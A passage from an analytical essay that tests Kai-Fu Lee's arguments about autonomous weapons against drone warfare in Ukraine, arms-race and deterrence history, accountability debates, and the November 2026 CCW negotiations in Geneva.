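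Lee also warned that autonomous weapons could pick out people by face or gait, which would make possible the genocide of "any group of people". *AI At War* (King, 2023) quotes a BBC lecture in which Russell gave the same warning, imagining weapons that kill every man of fighting age in a city. No publicly documented attack has involved a drone choosing its victims by face or ethnicity. Russian drone pilots, who could see whom they were attacking, have hunted civilians in and around Kherson so often that people call it a "human safari". A UN inquiry found that these attacks amount to crimes against humanity. In Darfur, the western region of Sudan that includes El Fasher, gunmen have carried out ethnic massacres without recognition software.

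### Whether this is a revolution

Lee did not define "revolution", but a reasonable test is that a weapon revolutionizes war if armies have to reorganize around it, and armies that fail to do so lose to those that do. Reorganizing matters because, as Horowitz (2018) argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, a technology's effect often depends as much on how people adopt it as on the technology itself. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier but at first imagined it as a base for planes that would spot for battleships. Japan and the United States used it as a mobile airfield, which transformed naval warfare.

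Drones have forced armies to reorganize. Firsov says that Russian assault groups had 30 to 50 men at the start of the war and now have two to four. A Ukrainian military spokesman said in September 2026 that Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults, because drones now threaten anything within 20 kilometres of the front. Ukraine has created a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems, which Molloy calls a structural change rather than a temporary wartime measure. Eric Schmidt, who has an interest in the matter because his company makes the Hornet, describes an age of "precision mass" in Noema's *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here*, in which cheap drones give armies many accurate weapons, where they once had to choose between many inaccurate ones and a few accurate ones. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) warns that the global balance of power could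 shift rapidly towards China and other innovative countries unless the United States and Europe change course dramatically.

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Antonio Calcara and colleagues (2022) examined the use of larger drones in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. They concluded that drones are vulnerable to air defences and jamming, and do not give the attacker a lasting advantage. The early months of the war in Ukraine supported this, since big strike drones such as the Turkish Bayraktar failed against layered air defences (Meduza, 2025). But the argument applies less well to FPV drones, which are so cheap that an army can lose most of them and keep fighting.

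Stephen Biddle's *Back in the Trenches* (2023) compared losses in Ukraine with those of the world wars and found them less unusual than they looked. Biddle argued that troops who disperse, dig in and hide can survive new weapons, so the war in Ukraine showed evolution rather than revolution. He wrote before drones caused most of the casualties, and an army that attacks in groups of two or three soldiers has changed more than his article suggested. But the change also partly supports his argument, since he expected troops to cope by dispersing.

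Later sceptics accept that drones dominate in Ukraine but question the reason. OSW's *Game of drones* (2025), from a Warsaw think tank, notes that Kyiv sees drones as a way to offset Russia's superiority in artillery. An army with plenty of shells and aircraft might not need so many. In Forces News' *Stop the over-reliance on drones to win future battles*, Justin Bronk of RUSI warns Western armies against copying Ukraine's reliance on drones. Drones have not won the war. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia’s Drone Line Experiment* (2026) concludes that Russia's improvements in 2025 brought no decisive breakthrough. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* describes new ways Ukrainian units are combining infantry, armour and drones in an attack.

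Drones meet the first condition of the test above. The war in Ukraine can't show whether they meet the second, because both armies adapted at about the same time. "Revolution" seems a fair word for what has happened to infantry and tanks at the front, though not yet for war as a whole. Drones have not changed relations between great powers nearly as much as nuclear weapons did.

The cause also differs from the one Lee gave. King predicted in 2023 that people would keep operating the weapons that kill, and they mostly have. But the number of crews limits how many drones an army can fly at once, so autonomy could take the change much further. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) considers a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones plausible within the next few years.

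## Arms race, deterrence and Lee's three remedies

Lee believed that fear of rivals would push states into building autonomous weapons, and that nothing like nuclear deterrence would hold them back. His argument runs as follows:

1. Rivals are nearly certain to build autonomous weapons, so any ambitious country will feel compelled to build them too.
2. Fear of retaliation deters an attack only if the victim can tell who made it.
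3. A surprise attack with autonomous weapons may be untraceable, and may come from terrorists.
4. Nothing therefore restrains the race, which will become a "race toward oblivion".

The conclusion doesn't follow, because deterrence discourages states from using a weapon but does not stop them from building it. The United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other for decades while the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew to about 70,000, nearly all of them theirs. Lee himself gives that contest as an example of an arms race. His premises better support the claim that states will use autonomous weapons more readily than nuclear ones, which is surely right but is just as true of rifles and artillery.

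### Whether states are racing

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Its stated aim was to offset China's advantage in numbers. It reportedly delivered hundreds by the deadline. The Pentagon later set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, as Stanciuc notes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). Less is public about China's programmes. In 2020 a state-owned Chinese electronics company showed a truck that can launch 48 small attack drones, but the footage did not show how many trucks the army would buy or who would choose the drones' targets. The American programme also uses the word "autonomous" loosely, since one of the weapons chosen for Replicator was the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition whose operator picks the target.

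Replicator fits Lee's first premise well, since its purpose was to keep up with a rival. Ukraine fits it less well. Mykhailo Fedorov, then deputy prime minister, said "We strive for full autonomy" in an interview quoted in Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting*. Ukraine wants autonomy because of jamming and a limited number of drone crews, and would have both problems even if Russia had no autonomous weapons. Countries also don't always need to copy a rival's weapon, since nets and interceptor drones are often a better response to an attack drone than another attack drone.

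Some states also say they will hold back. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons that involve no human at all, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Such a statement is easy to make, and it leaves room for weapons with only slight human involvement. Still, Japan has China, Russia and North Korea for neighbours, so by Lee's argument it should feel compelled to develop autonomous weapons.

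Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, rejects the term "arms race". According to Rodriguez's summary of her interview with him, he thinks the United States and China are in an "adoption competition", and that the military whose culture can best absorb the technology will win. Scharre points out that AI accounts for only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget. This is good evidence against a race in spending, but weaker evidence against the race Lee described. Lee worried that these weapons would be cheap, and a race in cheap weapons might hardly show up in a defence budget.

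### Untraceable attacks

A piloted drone exchanges radio signals with its operator, which can help defenders find the operator. An autonomous drone may transmit nothing, but it has to carry its instructions on board, and these can also help identify the attacker. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian investigators said they read the drone's route and target types from its computer. That is a weak test of Lee's premise because Russia was already at war with Ukraine and was the obvious suspect. A careful attacker would also encrypt the data, and a module that anyone can buy does not identify the buyer.

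The attack on Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais in September 2019 is a better test, although it did not depend on autonomous weapons in Lee's sense. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, said they had launched the drones and cruise missiles. Saudi Arabia displayed the wreckage and, with the United States, blamed Iran, which denied involvement. UN experts later thought it unlikely that the Houthis had launched the attack. Neither Saudi Arabia nor the United States openly struck Iran in return. Investigators learned a great deal from the debris, but the remaining doubt made it easier for everyone to avoid a war.

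This partly supports Lee. An attacker needs only enough deniability to make the victim hesitate. But governments sometimes retaliate on strong suspicion, so the attacker cannot count on that hesitation. The Saudi case also shows that remotely directed or pre-programmed weapons already offer deniability. Lee's point about terrorists is stronger, because a group with no territory or population to protect has less to fear from retaliation, whatever weapon it uses.

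### Escalation

Lee feared that autonomous weapons would make war too fast to control. He argued that a machine trained for one task lacks common sense and will never fully understand the consequences of what it does. If two sides' machines respond to each other within seconds, a mistake could become a war before any leader hears of it.

A false alarm in 1983 shows why he might worry. The Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, but Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report to be false, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more. A system trained only to recognize launches would not have reasoned that way.

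There is no well-known case of an autonomous weapon causing or worsening a crisis between states. This is weak evidence that the danger is small, because armies have hardly used such weapons. According to Swissinfo, the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) still could not confirm in August 2026 that anyone had ever used one. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that it might take several decades before war becomes too fast for humans to manage.

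Uncrewed weapons can also make a crisis easier to contain. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. People operated that drone, and people decided not to retaliate. The case suggests that using weapons without crews may lower the risk of escalation, but that the risk may rise if people no longer decide whether to retaliate. According to Rodriguez's summary, Scharre proposes "circuit breakers" as a remedy, a term from stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. Scharre is especially worried about automation in the command of nuclear weapons, which must always work when a leader authorizes their use and never otherwise.

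### Morality and responsibility

Lee considered his moral objection the strongest, and it would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. He wrote that nearly all ethical and religious traditions require strong justification and scrutiny before anyone takes a life.

The usual reply is that the number of people wrongly killed is what matters. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for many years that machines could behave better than soldiers, since they feel no fear or anger and need not shoot first to protect themselves. Lee accepted a version of this argument when he listed sparing civilians among the benefits of autonomous weapons. In a paper for the UN talks in November 2026, the United States also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly. This could be true, but there is no evidence for it from combat yet, and the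 drone in the best-documented attack killed three civilians after failing to avoid a wall.

Lee also objected that it would be unclear who was to blame for an error. He compared this to assigning blame when a self-driving car runs over a pedestrian, and feared that aggressors would escape responsibility. Governments reply that commanders remain responsible for the weapons they use. 日本時事新聞 reports that the CCW's expert group agreed in September 2026 that responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

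That answer works well for Zaporizhzhia, where people chose the petrol station, but less well for the Russian V2U drones that reportedly left their planned route in 2025 and attacked vehicles and civilians. Criminal liability usually depends on what a person intended, knew or should have foreseen, and whoever launched those drones may not have foreseen the attack. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that such cases leave nobody who can fairly be held responsible. This gap in responsibility is real but narrower than Lee suggested. A commander could be blamed for using a weapon whose behaviour he could not predict, and a state can owe compensation for what its forces do even if no individual is guilty.

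### Keeping a human in the loop

Lee considered three remedies, found fault with each and endorsed none. The first was to have a person make every lethal decision. He objected that autonomous weapons get much of their power from operating without human involvement, so a country that wanted to win the arms race might refuse to adopt the rule. He added that the rule would be hard to enforce and easy to evade, and that its value would depend on the moral character of the person deciding.

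Ukraine's experience counts against the first objection, at least for now. Its drones cause most Russian casualties although people choose nearly all the targets, and terminal guidance already gives armies much of what they want from autonomy. Requiring human approval is a bigger disadvantage when there are too few crews to watch every drone, when the link fails before anyone has found a target, or in missile defence, where a few seconds can matter.

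His objection about enforcement holds up better. No outsider can check the Azov officer's assurance that operators decide on every Hornet strike. Operators may also lack moral character. Russian pilots have hunted civilians around Kherson while watching them on a screen. A more ordinary problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too much. Keeping a human in the loop adds little protection if that person approves whatever the software marks.

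American policy requires less than Lee's first remedy. The Pentagon's directive, as revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could satisfy this by deciding where, when and against what to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets. The UN talks have moved in the same direction. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that their draft text called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". In September, the expert group agreed on measures that include a responsible human chain of command, limits on target types, area and duration, and a way to switch the weapon off where feasible. These measures restrict a weapon in advance but do not require a person to approve each attack.

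### A ban

Of the three remedies, Lee viewed a ban most favorably. He admitted it would not be easy, but wrote that earlier bans on blinding lasers and on chemical and biological weapons "appear to have been effective".

The ban on blinding lasers is the closest legal precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons. The CCW's parties adopted it in 1995 by adding a protocol to the convention, before any army had used blinding lasers in war. By May 2026, 111 states had joined the protocol. But it bans only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies kept their laser rangefinders and target designators, so they gave up little, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons would require them to give up far more.

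The treaties on chemical and biological weapons cover more valuable arsenals, and their record is more mixed. The Soviet Union joined the biological weapons convention and then ran a huge secret programme. Syria joined the chemical weapons convention in 2013, and international investigators later found that its forces had used chemical weapons again. Most states have nevertheless complied, and inspectors, who can count shells and visit factories, have overseen the destruction of declared chemical stockpiles. With drones, the difference between a legal weapon and a banned one may be a software update, in which case counting them would not show whether a state was complying.

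The 1997 landmine treaty, which Lee did not mention, may be a more useful comparison. Mines, like armed drones, are cheap and easy to make. The treaty's supporters negotiated it outside the CCW, where the need for consensus had produced only weaker rules. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet the treaty greatly reduced the use of and trade in mines. Such a ban can weaken, though. Al-Monitor notes that several European countries have recently withdrawn because of the threat from Russia.

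### Regulation

Lee's third remedy was regulation, which he said faced two "extraordinarily difficult short-term obstacles": defining autonomous weapons precisely but not too broadly, and auditing compliance. For the very long term, he wondered whether countries might agree to fight only with robots, or only in software, though he admitted that this was hard to imagine. Such an agreement would also require the losing side to accept defeat while it still had soldiers.

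States have made some progress on defining autonomous weapons, since the expert group has agreed on a characterization. They have made hardly any progress on audit. An army could record who approved each strike, but it would also hold the records and have strong reason to withhold those of an unlawful attack.

Most supporters of a treaty now want to combine Lee's second and third remedies by banning some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest. The UN and the ICRC renewed a joint call for this in August 2026 (Keaten, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, 2026). The ICRC would ban weapons that target people and weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has made a similar proposal, which would cover weapons that target people "by design or in practice" (Edwards, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026).

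This approach avoids part of Lee's problem with definitions. The ban on targeting people would cover almost exactly the weapons he meant by true autonomy, while missile defences and anti-tank drones would fall under the restrictions. But a ban limited to a weapon's design might miss the Zaporizhzhia drone, which was apparently designed to find propane tanks. The existing law of war, which protects civilian objects, would be a better basis for condemning that attack.

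### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty. Support had been growing. In September 2025, 42 states, including France and Germany but not Britain, declared the draft ready for negotiation, according to Moyes (2025). A year later, Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

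On 29 October a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The resolution did not bind the CCW, where a single objection can block a decision. Midway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

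The proposals differed on legal force and speed. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year. Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair one of the conference's committees, offered a slower timetable. The United States wanted a non-binding document, arguing that states could revise it more easily as technology changed.

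| Proposal | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Draft protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | Draft protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Russia obstructed the conference from the first day. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes an opening dispute over observers' rights, and the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They negotiated informally instead. The fullest account of the last night is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), published by Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty. At about two in the morning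 on 21 November, delegates were considering a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

Accounts divide the blame differently. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules, but attributes the weakened outcome to Russia. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted binding rules. The final document names no objectors. The accounts are compatible if Russia did most of the visible blocking and the others shared its opposition to a binding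 mandate. Nobody can know whether the United States would have blocked the stronger text alone, because Russia's objection meant it never had to decide.

The adopted mandate is still a small advance. In 2021 the parties told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the group's record, GGE on LAWS (2022). In 2023 they asked for the elements of an instrument, and now they want the instrument itself. In 2028 the experts are to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, but they too must agree by consensus.

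UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who leaves office at the end of 2026, had set a 2026 deadline for states to go further. Al-Monitor says the deadline was for agreeing a binding instrument, while ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) says it was for launching negotiations. States have missed it on either account.

Lee wrote in 2021 that the main obstacle to a ban was opposition from the United States, Britain and Russia, which said it was too early. His list was incomplete. Three months later, *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) added India and Israel. Five years on, the United States and Russia remain the main opponents, and Israel has joined them in voting against negotiations. Britain was not among the five countries that voted no in October, though it reportedly still resists binding rules. The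 United States has changed its argument more than its position, and in its November paper it argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, an objection that waiting would not necessarily remove.

Some supporters of a treaty now want to do what others did over landmines and negotiate outside the CCW, where no single state could block them. Such a treaty would bind only the countries that joined it. The states most likely to stay out are those with the most advanced technology, and Japan argued in 2024 that rules need those states' participation to be effective.
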